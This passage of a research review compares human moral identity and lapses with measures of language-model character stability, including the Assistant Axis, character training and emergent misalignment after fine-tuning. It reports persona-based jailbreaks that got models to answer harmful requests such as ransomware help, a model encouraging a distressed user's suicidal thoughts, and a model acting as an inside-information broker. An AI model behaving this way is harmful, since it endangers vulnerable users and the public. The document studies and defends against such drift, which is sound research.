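A positive γ means that people with a stronger moral identity ended up behaving better than their earlier conduct predicted. It looks like evidence of resistance, but it can appear when nobody has changed at all. Suppose that everyone's true conduct stays the same, that identity correlates .22 with measured conduct both times, and that the two measurements of conduct correlate .5 because each is noisy. With all the scores standardized,

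γ = (.22 − .22 × .5) / (1 − .22²) ≈ .12

A noisy record of earlier conduct shows only partly how honest someone was, and the identity score supplies some of the missing information. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording conduct several times before any pressure begins. They would also need a comparison group that faces no pressure, since conduct may change for other reasons.

### Whether moral identity itself stays put

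Moral identity could hardly keep conduct steady for years if it changed every few weeks. Aquino and Reed found a correlation of only .49 between internalization scores four to six weeks apart, which suggested that it might change that quickly. In the diary study *Daily moral identity* (2021), 138 people rated how important being honest, fair and caring was to their sense of self every day for 50 days. Stable differences between people accounted for 64% of the variance, and day-to-day changes within people accounted for the other 36%.

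In other words, a person's typical daily swing was about three quarters as large as the typical difference between people (√(36/64) = .75). One day's rating is therefore a poor guide to someone's usual level. A week's ratings are much better. If the daily swings are independent of one another, the average of seven ratings should correlate about .93 with the average from another week:

(7 × .64) / (1 + 6 × .64) ≈ .93

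To predict drift, researchers should probably use such averages instead of a single questionnaire. But 50 days is too short to show whether someone's moral identity fades over a year of adjusted reports.

Participants in *Daily moral identity* also reported their feelings of integrity and compassion. These feelings were more strongly related to moral identity across people than across one person's days. That fits the idea of a stable trait, though people can feel they have integrity without acting with it. Repeated sampling of people's daily lives suggests the opposite pattern for actions, with moral identity more strongly related to moral action across one person's moments than across people. If that pattern holds, an honest employee may be most at risk on days when honesty is far from their mind, as the social-cognitive account predicts.

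Evidence on age is hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues found a correlation of only .02 between age and moral identity, but they also describe *Age-related differences in moral identity across adulthood* (Krettenauer, Murua and Jia, 2016) as showing that moral identity keeps developing well into middle age. The standard questionnaires may miss how moral identity matures, an explanation Hertz and Krettenauer suggested when they also found no effect of age. Comparing people of different ages also cannot show how much any one person changed, and a correlation of zero is compatible with large gains in some people and equal losses in others.

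Workplaces may also shape moral identity. Xu and colleagues found that employees with a stronger moral identity tended to have leaders who modelled and rewarded ethical conduct (correlation of .24, 26 samples). These employees also tended to work in an ethical climate, where colleagues share an understanding that ethics matters (.20, 14 samples). The confidence interval for climate ran from .02 to .37, so that link could be very weak. Some other leadership styles had correlations above .5, including servant leadership, in which leaders put their followers' needs first. Each of those correlations came from three to eight samples, and a test indicated possible publication bias in the servant leadership result.

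Xu and colleagues treated moral identity as the outcome regardless of its role in the original studies, so their results cannot show that good leaders strengthen it. Honest people may choose honest employers. They may also view their managers more kindly, which could affect the results because employees often rate both their leaders and themselves.

If leaders shape moral identity, a strong one protects less than it seems to. A manager who asks an employee for a false figure may also weaken the employee's sense that honesty matters over several years. An identity score from before the first request would then be out of date. Moral identity may be less pliable than this, since it correlated more strongly with dispositions such as integrity (.56) and proneness to guilt (.47) than with ethical climate. But most of these dispositions were also measured by questionnaire, and answers to similar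 questions tend to agree.

### Objections to the questionnaire

People may flatter themselves when they answer questions about their moral identity. Xu and colleagues combined 28 samples and found a correlation of only .07, which was not statistically significant, between moral identity and social desirability, the tendency to present oneself favourably. But scales meant to detect self-flattery may not work well. *Personality traits (un)related to dishonest behavior* (2024), a preregistered study of 1,916 people, found that neither impression-management scales nor lie scales were related to actual cheating for gain. If such a scale can't pick out people who cheat, a low correlation with it is weak evidence that people describe their moral identity honestly.

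Comparing identity scores with conduct that participants do not report themselves is more informative. Hertz and Krettenauer found an average correlation of .25 in studies that used self-reports for both, and .21 in studies that combined self-reported identity with observed behaviour or other people's reports. Using self-reports for both therefore seems to inflate the correlation only modestly. The true inflation could be somewhat larger, because friends and colleagues may believe the image that a person presents. But the correlation of .17 for observed behaviour alone probably underestimates the link with a person's usual conduct, because many of those studies observed a single act in a laboratory.

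A deeper problem is that any fixed list of moral traits may reflect the standards of the researchers' own group, as Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) point out in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person’s Overall Moral Goodness*. Aquino and Reed's nine traits came from business students, and the list leaves out loyalty, which many people would put near the top. This could be why moral identity seemed to predict behaviour less well in collectivistic cultures. But Lefebvre and Krettenauer found no cultural difference in the link between moral identity and moral emotions, which would be surprising if the questionnaire simply failed in those cultures. Perhaps it measures something real there, but group norms have more influence on what people do.

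Sun and Schwitzgebel argue that the validity of such measures depends on their purpose, and that researchers can reasonably use self-reports to measure how people see their own morality. Moral identity concerns how people see themselves, so this objection weakens self-reports of conduct more than self-reports of moral identity. Bollich and colleagues drew the same distinction.

For predicting drift, the greater difficulty is that internalization scores bunch near the top of the scale. Defenders of moral identity can reply that a crude measure makes the link with conduct look weaker than it is. If we take the correlation of .49 between repeated internalization scores, borrow a figure of .5 for the stability of conduct from the recordings, and treat all the instability as noise, the corrected correlation would be

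.22 / √(.49 × .5) ≈ .44

That would be a substantial link, but the correction is valid only if people's moral identity and conduct stayed constant and the scores changed because of measurement error. If the people themselves changed, the correction removes, as noise, some of the drift that researchers want to predict.

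## Experiments on what people do after a lapse or under pressure

Experiments avoid part of this problem because the researchers decide when the lapse happens. Some participants do something slightly wrong, or recall or imagine doing it, while others do something neutral. If enough people take part, any sizeable difference in how the two groups then behave comes from the lapse, not from noisy scores. These experiments are the closest human counterpart to narrow fine-tuning on harmful data.

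On average, one bad act in these experiments does not lead to another. A few studies suggest that people with a strong moral identity are less likely than others to behave worse after a lapse, but the samples are small and many of the situations are imaginary. Research on dishonesty is also often unreliable. *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* examined 286 test statistics from 99 articles and estimated that a low share of the results would replicate. Of the 61 articles with more than one such statistic, 11 contained results that looked too good to be true.

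### Whether small lapses grow

*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reports four experiments that provide the best-known evidence of escalation. In one of them, described by the Association for Psychological Science in *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved maths problems in three rounds, checked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes on the worksheets let the researchers work out who had taken too much. One group could take $2.50 for each correct answer in every round. Another earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 per correct answer in the last. For the remaining students, the payment per correct answer rose gradually, from $0.25 to $1.00 to $2.50. These students cheated at about twice the rate of the others.

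The group on a steady $2.50 had at least as much to gain in every round, so temptation alone can't explain the difference. But each group had only about 24 students, so the doubling is a rough estimate.

Welsh and colleagues attribute the escalation to moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their actions don't violate their standards. A few stolen cents are easy to excuse, and people can then reuse the excuse when the sums get larger. In one experiment, asking participants to think about risks and bad outcomes just before they could cheat prevented it. Mulder and van Dijk (2020), in *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*, point out that the evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Welsh and colleagues measured people's excuses but did not induce them, and people who are inclined to cheat more and more may simply also be inclined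 to make excuses.

Garrett, Sharot and colleagues reported in 2016 that repetition alone can make dishonesty grow. According to Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, 80 adults saw large photographs of a jar holding between £15 and £35 in pennies and advised a partner, who they believed had a smaller picture, on how much it contained. In conditions where they gained by giving bad advice, they became more dishonest over the course of the task. Brain scans showed that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less and less to these self-serving lies. *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, a review, adds that a drop in this response from one trial to the next predicted a bigger lie on the trial after that. Sharot's explanation is that lying feels less bad each time. This is plausible, but the scans cannot show that the fading response caused the bigger lies.

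In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, by contrast, dishonesty tended to decline over time, though this finding was exploratory. This may be because participants earned money on every correct trial, so the reward lost its appeal as it accumulated, whereas Garrett and colleagues paid for one trial chosen at random. Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, reports four experiments in which people tended to turn to corruption abruptly rather than gradually. There are few studies of slippery slopes, considering how often people talk about them. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) notes that escalation has had much less attention in morality than in binge eating or addiction. Dishonesty probably escalates under some conditions, but it doesn't always.

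### What usually follows a good or bad act

Far more experiments have studied only two acts in a row. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, combined 217 results from 31,242 participants on what people do after a good act, and 132 results from 14,443 participants on what they do after a bad one. In every experiment, researchers chose at random who would perform, recall or imagine the first act, and the second act came in the same session.

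After a good or bad act, people can balance it by doing the opposite, or they can stay consistent. The table gives the average effects as Hedges' g, the difference between the groups in standard deviations. With a g of 0.25, a person picked at random from the higher-scoring group has about a 57% chance of outscoring a person picked at random from the other. For comparison, the correlation of .22 between moral identity and conduct corresponds to a g of about 0.45.

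| First act | Next opportunity | Results | Average effect (g) | After correcting for missing studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | To do harm, such as cheating | 67 | 0.25, more harm | −0.04 or 0.00 |
| Good | To agree to a larger request for help | 37 | 0.44, more help | No reduction |
| Good | To help in other ways | 109 | About 0 | – |
| Bad | To help, such as by donating | 113 | 0.27, more help | −0.01 or 0.12 |
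| Bad | To do harm | 18 | About 0 | – |

The last row is the most relevant to drift. On average, people who had just done something bad did no more harm than the others when they got the chance. If one lapse led to another, they should have done more. But this rests on only 18 results, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.28 (more harm) to 0.24 (less harm), so a modest effect in either direction is possible.

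People tended to help more after a bad act. Ferguson and colleagues think that missing studies have inflated their averages, and after correction this effect may be close to zero. But they advise against treating the corrected figures as the true ones, because the methods can overcorrect when samples are small and results vary a lot.

The effect was about the same after people had harmed someone (0.25) as after they had only failed to help (0.27). The usual explanation for this extra help is that people want to repair their image of themselves as moral, but if so, they should help more after worse acts. Guilt is another possible explanation, which the meta-analysis could not test.

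Effron and Conway proposed in 2015 that people stay consistent after a good act if it reminds them that morality is part of who they are, but feel free to do something worse if they think only about the act itself. Ferguson and colleagues sorted the experiments by whether the task drew attention to identity or to behaviour, and found no detectable difference after either good or bad acts. After a good act, the average effect was −0.06 (slightly towards consistency) when the task drew attention to identity and 0.04 when it drew attention to behaviour. After a bad act, the averages were 0.18 and 0.24, both towards compensation.

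Ferguson and colleagues compared tasks, not questionnaire scores, so their results do not show whether people with a stronger moral identity respond differently. Some of the tasks may also do little to make people think about their moral identity. Writing about oneself in moral terms made students more cooperative in the small experiment by Aquino and colleagues, but it reduced donations to charity when another team tried it, and a later replication found no effect.

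Most of these experiments were also too small to show who responds differently. The median study of a good first act had 84 participants. An effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors in size for a study to detect it 80% of the time, so with two equal groups and a g of 0.25 the number of participants needed is

(2 × 2.8 / 0.25)² ≈ 500

A study needs about 2,000 participants to detect that the effect is 0.25 in the half with the weaker moral identity and zero in the other half. That is four times as many as it needs to detect an effect of 0.25 across all participants.

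### How much licensing there is

Two earlier meta-analyses found an average effect of just over 0.3 for moral licensing, in which a good act excuses a later bad one. Both included only experiments in which the researchers had predicted licensing, and Ferguson and colleagues note that this left out much of the evidence for consistency.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, noted that large studies had found much less moral licensing. Two sets of replications, with 801 and 1,274 participants, found none. A third, with 3,134 participants, found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original experiment.

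Kuper and Bott corrected the average effect for publication bias in two ways. One method plots the effect in each study against its standard error. If researchers publish small studies mainly when they find an effect, the least precise studies will show the largest effects. Extending the trend to a standard error of zero estimates the effect in a perfectly precise study, which was −0.05. The other method estimates how much less often researchers publish nonsignificant results and adjusts for the gap, which gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first figure could be too low and the second too high. They also found that an effect of about 0.5 appeared as 3.2 in one of the earlier meta-analyses, because the original paper had labelled its standard errors as standard deviations.

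So licensing is probably real in some settings but small. It may also have more to do with reputation than with conscience. A manager who has seen an employee file accurate reports for ten years may give them the benefit of the doubt over one odd figure, whatever the employee privately thinks. The evidence is mixed. Ferguson and colleagues cite one study that found licensing only when both acts were public, and another that found it only when the second act was private. In their own analysis, they found no detectable difference between experiments that tried to make the two acts seem to have separate audiences (−0.09) and those that did not (0.04). But only 28 results came from experiments with separate audiences, so the analysis could have missed a moderate difference.

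### Who gets worse after a lapse

A test of resistance to drift has to measure both participants' moral identity and what they do after a lapse. Mulder and Aquino measured both in studies published in 2013. People with a stronger moral identity were more likely to make up for lying in a game, or for benefiting themselves at someone else's expense, by later being honest or giving to charity.

Of these, only being honest the next time is a return to the earlier baseline. An employee who falsifies a figure every quarter and donates to charity each time could feel that the donations make up for it, while falsifying figures becomes routine.

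Mulder and van Dijk then tested whether the effect of excuses depends on a person's moral identity. In their first two experiments, participants imagined either giving in to a temptation or resisting it. They then wrote arguments that giving in was acceptable (excuses) or that it was wrong (objections), and said what they would do in a second, similar situation.

In the first experiment, about 350 people considered a scenario about business expenses. Four diners split a €40 bill written in a language that the accounts department could not read, so the participant could claim the whole amount instead of their €10 share. Among those who had imagined overclaiming, writing excuses instead of objections increased the intention to do it again. The increase was about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale for people with a weak moral identity and about 0.8 points for people with a strong one. The overall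 pattern was only marginally significant (p = .08).

In the second experiment, which gave clearer results, about 150 students said what they would do if a trader gave them too much change. They had completed a moral identity questionnaire a month earlier, so it was unlikely to have put morality on their minds. After an imagined lapse, excuses raised the intention to keep the money by about one point on a four-point scale among students with a weak moral identity and had essentially no effect among those with a strong one.

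Neither experiment included people who wrote no arguments, so we can't tell whether writing excuses made people less honest or writing objections made them more honest. Imagining a lapse did not consistently make people less honest either. In the first experiment, people who had imagined an honest claim were more inclined to overclaim the next time, by about half a point, than those who had imagined a dishonest one. In the second, the difference was in the opposite direction and was not significant.

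In the third experiment, which involved real lies, each of 109 business students advised a partner on which of ten options would earn the partner the most. The options divided €50 between them, from everything for the partner to everything for the student, and the partner could not see the amounts. Recommending any option but the first was therefore a lie, and options further down the list gave the student more money. The students then wrote excuses for lying or objections to it, and advised a new partner.

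Moral identity did not predict who lied in the first round. Students with a stronger moral identity told slightly bigger lies, but the correlation (.14) was not significant. The 15% who were honest the first time were all honest again. Of the roughly 93 students who lied, 68% sent exactly the same message to the second partner. This is better described as repeating a lapse, though Mulder and van Dijk count it as a form of escalation.

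They scored the liars 1 if their second lie was bigger, 0 if it was the same and −1 if it was smaller or they told the truth. For each additional standard deviation of moral identity, the average score was 0.12 lower (p = .03), which means the share of liars who got worse, minus the share who improved, was about 12 percentage points lower.

This is the most direct evidence here that a strong moral identity helps people resist getting worse, not just behave well in the first place. It is still weak evidence, since only about 30 students changed their message. Students with a stronger moral identity may also have improved more partly because they started with slightly bigger lies, and extreme scores tend to move back towards the average. Excuses again seemed to matter more to students with a weak moral identity, but the effect in that group was only marginally significant (p = .07).

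### Excuses, cues and mistaken judgments

Mulder and van Dijk suggest that people with a strong moral identity find their own excuses less convincing, so they keep feeling guilty. Measures of guilt and acceptability supported this in the second experiment but not in the other two, possibly because Mulder and van Dijk took some of those measures too late.

An earlier study by Aquino and colleagues, from 2007, is consistent with this idea. They asked American students about the abuse of prisoners by US soldiers at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Students who agreed more with justifications for the abuse, such as that embarrassing photographs were trivial next to the harm Iraqis had done, felt less bad about it, but only if they had a weak moral identity. However, the students were judging other people's conduct, and strangers' excuses are easier to reject than one's own.

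A strong moral identity may make excuses rarer and less persuasive, but people who have one still make them. Mulder and van Dijk list four correlations between moral identity and a general tendency towards moral disengagement, ranging from −.24 to −.55. Even the strongest leaves about 70% of the variance unexplained. They also cite a negotiation study in which people who saw themselves as more moral were more likely to use certain kinds of excuse after concealing information. This would make sense if people who care most about being good also feel the most need to justify their lapses.

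Moral identity may also have no effect when the situation brings something else to mind, as the cash prize seemed to do in the salary negotiation experiment by Aquino and colleagues. If a situation can suppress moral identity, reminders should be able to restore it. In a well-known 2008 study, people cheated less after listing the Ten Commandments. But 19 laboratories with 4,674 participants in total could not reproduce the result (Medical Xpress, *No evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating behavior, replication effort concludes*, 2018). The social-cognitive account could still be right, because listing commandments may not make people think about who they are. But the failed replication is a reason to doubt the much smaller experiments in which reminders seemed to work.

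According to Live Science's *Oddly, Hypocrisy Rooted in High Morals*, Reynolds and Ceranic found that people who think of themselves as highly moral can become the worst cheaters when it is unclear what is right and wrong. A student might justify cheating on a test as a step towards becoming a doctor and helping people.

The likely reason is that moral identity makes people act more firmly on whatever they judge to be right. That would protect the honest employee against a bribe, because nobody thinks taking one is a good deed. But if the manager says that adjusting one figure will save the jobs of 40 colleagues, an employee who believes this and cares a great deal about being compassionate may falsify the report more readily than one who doesn't much care.

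### How long the effects last and how far they spread

All of this evidence concerns the moments after a lapse, whereas drift is a lasting change. Ferguson and colleagues sensibly isolated the effect of a single act by excluding any study that measured the second act in a later session, because other events in between might have affected it. But an employee who adjusts a figure in March may not write the next report for three months, and the excuses, praise or guilt in between may matter more than the act itself.

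Most participants also did not choose their lapses. Researchers told them what to recall or imagine, or set up a situation that made the act likely. People probably learn less about themselves from an act that somebody else arranged, so these experiments may underestimate how much a freely chosen lapse changes them. The third experiment by Mulder and van Dijk avoids this problem because the students decided for themselves whether to lie, but this also means that the liars and the honest students may have differed from the start.

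There is even less evidence on whether a lapse spreads to other kinds of conduct. In 48 of the 132 results on bad first acts, the second act belonged to a different moral domain, such as a donation to charity after a lie. People compensated about as much across domains (0.30) as within one (0.22). But most of these experiments gave people a chance to help, not to do harm. At most 18 results (the last row of the table) could show whether one kind of wrongdoing leads to another, which would be the human equivalent of emergent misalignment.

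Mulder and van Dijk suggest that how far dishonesty spreads after a lapse depends on how general the person's excuse is. Someone who has overclaimed expenses may reason that everyone is dishonest now and then, which would also excuse cheating on an exam. If they reason that the sum is tiny next to the company's revenue, the excuse covers little beyond the company's money. These two kinds of excuse are similar to training examples that imply a generally malicious assistant and examples that imply a narrow exception. Researchers could test the idea in people fairly easily by assigning them broad or narrow excuses and then giving them a chance to cheat at something unrelated.

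## Ways to measure how strong a model's character is

Psychologists have a standard questionnaire for moral identity, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure the strength of a language model's character. Candidates include where the Assistant persona sits among the characters a model can play, how well a trained character withstands attempts to change it, how consistently a model answers in a role, and how it describes itself. These measure different things, and nobody has yet shown that any of them predicts resistance to fine-tuning.

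### Building the Assistant Axis

The most developed measure of position is the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues built one for each of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) in five steps:

1. They drew up five instructions for each of 275 roles, along with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently. One asks how the model views people who take credit for others' work.
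2. The model answered every question under every instruction, which gave 5 × 240 = 1,200 responses per role.
3. A second model judged whether each response was fully in role, partly in role (still calling itself an AI) or not in role at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the last group.
4. For each role, they averaged the activations in a middle layer over all the words of the remaining responses. The result is a role vector, a single point that stands for that character. Fully and partly played versions of a role got separate vectors.
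5. They collected another 1,200 responses with a neutral instruction, such as "Respond as yourself", or none, and averaged them in the same way. Subtracting the mean of the fully played role vectors from this default average gave the Assistant Axis.

If d is the default average and r̄ is the mean of the role vectors, the axis can be written as a direction of length 1:

v = (d − r̄) / ‖d − r̄‖

To find where a response lies along the axis, we multiply each number in its average activations, h, by the matching number in v and add up the results:

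s = ⟨h, v⟩ = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

This sum is called the projection. In two dimensions, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 10), it would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. A higher projection means the model is closer to its usual Assistant persona.

Drift is then the change in the average projection when the model answers the same questions before and after fine-tuning. To compare models, we can divide it by the spread of the roles, meaning the standard deviation of the role vectors' projections before fine-tuning:

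drift = (s_after − s_before) / σ_roles

If the spread is 4 and the default persona's projection falls from 11 to 9, the drift is −0.5, or half the typical spread between characters. Lu and colleagues used projections to follow conversations, so using them to measure drift from fine-tuning extends their method.

Drift has to be rescaled before models can be compared, because activations are much larger in some models than in others. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found a roughly 80-fold range across the models they studied, and they divided drift by the overall size of the original activations. Dividing by the spread of roles instead gives a result that is easier to interpret, since much of what activations encode has nothing to do with character. In ordinary conversations, the directions that separated Lu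 and colleagues' roles accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations. But a model that is bad at playing roles will have a small spread, which makes any given movement look larger.

Researchers also need to keep the original axis, as Nghiem and colleagues did with their own directions. Rebuilding the axis after fine-tuning would make the new default persona define the Assistant end, so a model that had changed completely could appear not to have moved.

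### What the axis shows

The axis is defined so that the default persona always lies further towards the Assistant end than the average role, so a fairer test of whether the default persona is special leaves it out at first. Lu and colleagues ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, on the role vectors alone. The first component ran from fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and it ordered the roles in nearly the same way in all three models.

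They then placed the default persona on this component, scaled so that the two most extreme roles were at 0 and 1. The persona was only 0.03 from one end. On each of the next nine components it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, so the Assistant is an unremarkable character in other respects. The first component also points in much the same direction as the Assistant Axis (their cosine similarity is above 0.71 in the middle layers, where 1 would mean identical directions). However, the analysis included roles the model only partly played, so the component may reflect both how thoroughly the model was playing a role and which role it was.

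A position at the edge means that the Assistant is unlike most other characters, and that almost any change of character will move the model in the same direction along the axis. It does not mean that the model holds the persona firmly.

Steering showed that the axis affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen away from the Assistant end of the axis and told it to be an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. They also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks told the models to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% when they received the same requests alone. Steering towards the Assistant end reduced the harmful answers considerably.

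Position also predicts harmful answers to some extent. Lu and colleagues had the models answer an innocuous question in each role, then asked a harmful one, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for about 15 to 27% of the variance. Some of the remaining variance depends on which character replaces the Assistant. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but the models gave more harmful answers as demons.

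Lu and colleagues concluded that a model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message rather than on the model's previous position. Numerical summaries of the meaning of 15,000 user messages explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the position of the next response, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous response. They also note that the two influences are hard to separate completely because the message itself depends on the conversation so far.

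This is one reason they describe models as only loosely tethered to the Assistant persona. The other is that models can drift away from it without anyone trying to make them. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

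Lu and colleagues could prevent much of this with activation capping, which stops the projection from falling below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If the projection is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Otherwise, it leaves the activations unchanged. In the two-dimensional example with a threshold of 13, the formula would add 2v to the activations, raising the projection from 11 to 13. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

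The tether still seems to pull a model back, though. In another conversation, a jailbreak got Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and it consistently answered unethical requests. After the user asked several ordinary questions that called for explanations, Qwen's projection returned to the Assistant range. It then refused a request about fake passports in half of the reruns.

The bigger problem for our question is that all of this evidence concerns conversations, not fine-tuning. A model that readily plays a demon when told to may still have a default persona that is hard to retrain, just as a versatile actor can have a steady character offstage. Lu and colleagues also studied only three models, too few to show whether position predicts how models differ, and none was a frontier or reasoning model.

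Nghiem and colleagues measured how models' activations moved during fine-tuning, using directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. In two of their four main models, training on harmless maths problems moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Distance could also be misleading, since two versions of Llama 3.1 8B moved equally far along the main direction of drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. The full profile of seven traits distinguished the two versions, so a single axis probably leaves out something important.

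### Training a character and testing its depth

Researchers can also give a model a new character and test how hard it is to dislodge. Companies use character training to give their models stable traits and values, but they have not published full details of their methods. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) developed the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They used it to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on 11 personas each, including loving, sarcastic and misaligned ones.

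Each persona began with a constitution, a document describing the intended character. These constitutions were short, with about ten first-person statements each. The one for the humorous persona, for example, includes a statement that it is not afraid to tease users gently.

The second stage is preference training. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its context, and the smaller model being trained answered the same prompts without it. Training then made answers like the larger model's more probable relative to answers like the smaller model's. Maiya and colleagues call this stage distillation because it transfers the larger model's portrayal of the character to the smaller one.

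In the third stage, the model generates its own training data about its new character. It answered ten reflective prompts 1,000 times each, including one for a long Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then trained it on the resulting 12,000 texts to fill in details that the constitution left out. For instance, the nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

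To test the depth of the new characters, Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. They reasoned that a model would abandon a shallow role and return to being the usual helpful assistant, but would keep a deeply trained character because it already treated that character as its real self. A classifier trained to recognise the 11 personas then predicted which persona each answer came from. Characters created by training persisted best on average. Those created only by an instruction often disappeared, while those created by steering persisted well in two models and poorly in Qwen.

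In a second test, the prefill test, the original model, before character training, answered a question in its usual style. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue the conversation as if the first answer were its own. The table gives F1 scores for how well the classifier recognised the persona in the trained model's answer. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and is high only if the classifier finds most of a persona's answers and rarely mistakes other answers for them.

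| Model | F1 after preference training only | F1 after introspective training as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The introspective stage therefore closed between 59% and 76% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Because this stage also involved more training, the test cannot show how much of the gain came from introspection itself.

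Maiya and colleagues also measured preferences between about 150 traits. They offered a model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without revealing which. Another model guessed from the answer which trait it had chosen. After 25,000 choices, they calculated an Elo score for each trait, the kind of rating used to rank chess players from the results of their games. Most traits had similar scores before character training, but the scores were much more spread out afterwards, so the models favoured some traits and avoided others more strongly. The three models' rankings also became more alike, with an average correlation of 0.44 at first and 0.87 after all three had learned the loving persona.

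Of these results, the spread of preferences is arguably closest to centrality in people, because it concerns which traits take priority over others. But GLM 4.5 Air both taught the characters and judged which traits the models had chosen, so the same concept of a loving assistant may have influenced both the training and the judgments. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity.

The depth tests also measure whether a persona is recognisable, and some personas are easier to recognise than others. Sarcasm can be obvious from one sentence, but a model could keep a gentle tone while its advice became worse. One ordinary answer followed by "Tell me more" is also very mild pressure compared with thousands of harmful training examples.

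### Whether a character carries over to other work

A character that is strong in conversation can also be nearly undetectable in other settings. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a May 2026 LessWrong forum post, reported a test of ten of the same personas in an agentic task, in which the model used software tools to complete a job and finished by sending an email. The same classifier then tried to identify the persona from the email.

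In ordinary chat, the F1 scores were 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma, close to the original results. In the emails, they ranged from 0.29 to 0.55, which is still better than guessing (about 0.09) or the 0.18 to 0.26 for models with preference training only. The introspective stage helped here too, but much of the character did not carry over to the emails.

The drop might appear because the classifier was trained on chat responses and is worse at classifying emails. A model might also have good reason to tone down its sarcasm when writing on someone else's behalf. To test this, the models also drafted the emails without tools or agentic instructions. Most of the drop came from the agentic setting and only some from the email format, so neither explanation accounts for the whole effect. All three models are small, however, and larger ones may generalise better.

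The Assistant persona of much larger models is not stable in agentic work either. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organizations and found that many substantially changed how they presented themselves during long coding sessions. Some changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed at all. Neither the developer nor the amount of reasoning a model did was enough to predict the size of the change. Lu and colleagues had found that coding kept models close to the Assistant, but their conversations ended after 15 turns, while some *ContextEcho* sessions ran to 1,500 steps.

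A single reminder of the intended persona largely restored the usual manner, which suggests that much of the change was temporary and so not drift in the sense used here. A measure of character strength should still cover several kinds of work, because a score from chat alone could miss most of the variation.

### Moral susceptibility and moral robustness

The remaining behavioural measures concern how a model plays other characters. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, introduced two scores based on a questionnaire with 30 questions about moral judgments, each answered from 0 to 5. A model answers every question ten times as each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, for 30,000 answers in all. Costa and Vicente later used the same scores to study emergent misalignment.

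Moral susceptibility, S, measures how much the characters differ from one another. For each question q, the researchers average each character's ten answers and take the standard deviation of these averages across characters, τ_q. S is the mean over the 30 questions:

S = (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ₃₀) / 30

Moral robustness, R, measures how consistently a model answers when it plays the same character again. The researchers take the standard deviation of the ten answers for each pair of character and question, average it over all 3,000 pairs to get σ̄, and invert the result:

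R = 1 / σ̄

If half the answers for a pair are 3 and half are 4, the standard deviation is about 0.5. If every pair varied this much, R would be about 2. If only one pair in ten did and the rest didn't vary at all, R would be about 20. The inversion therefore exaggerates differences between models that are all quite consistent.

That may partly explain why robustness varied more than tenfold across the 15 models that Costa, Alves and Vicente tested. Claude models scored far higher than the others, and model size made no difference. Susceptibility varied much less, did not depend on the developer, and was largely unrelated to robustness. Costa, Alves and Vicente suggest that robustness comes mainly from post-training and susceptibility from the original training text. If so, robustness is the better candidate for a measure of strength, because post-training is also where developers shape the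 Assistant.

Costa and Vicente then fine-tuned four models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two versions of Qwen, on insecure code. Susceptibility rose by 70% on average and robustness fell by 75%. An earlier version of their paper, which included DeepSeek-V3.1 in place of one of the Qwen models, reported a 55% rise in susceptibility and a 65% fall in robustness. They dropped DeepSeek because, after fine-tuning, it answered most of the open-ended questions with code.

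Training on secure code also reduced robustness, by 60%, so most of the 75% fall seems to come from fine-tuning of any kind. In terms of σ̄, a 75% fall means that answers vary four times as much as before, and a 60% fall means two and a half times as much.

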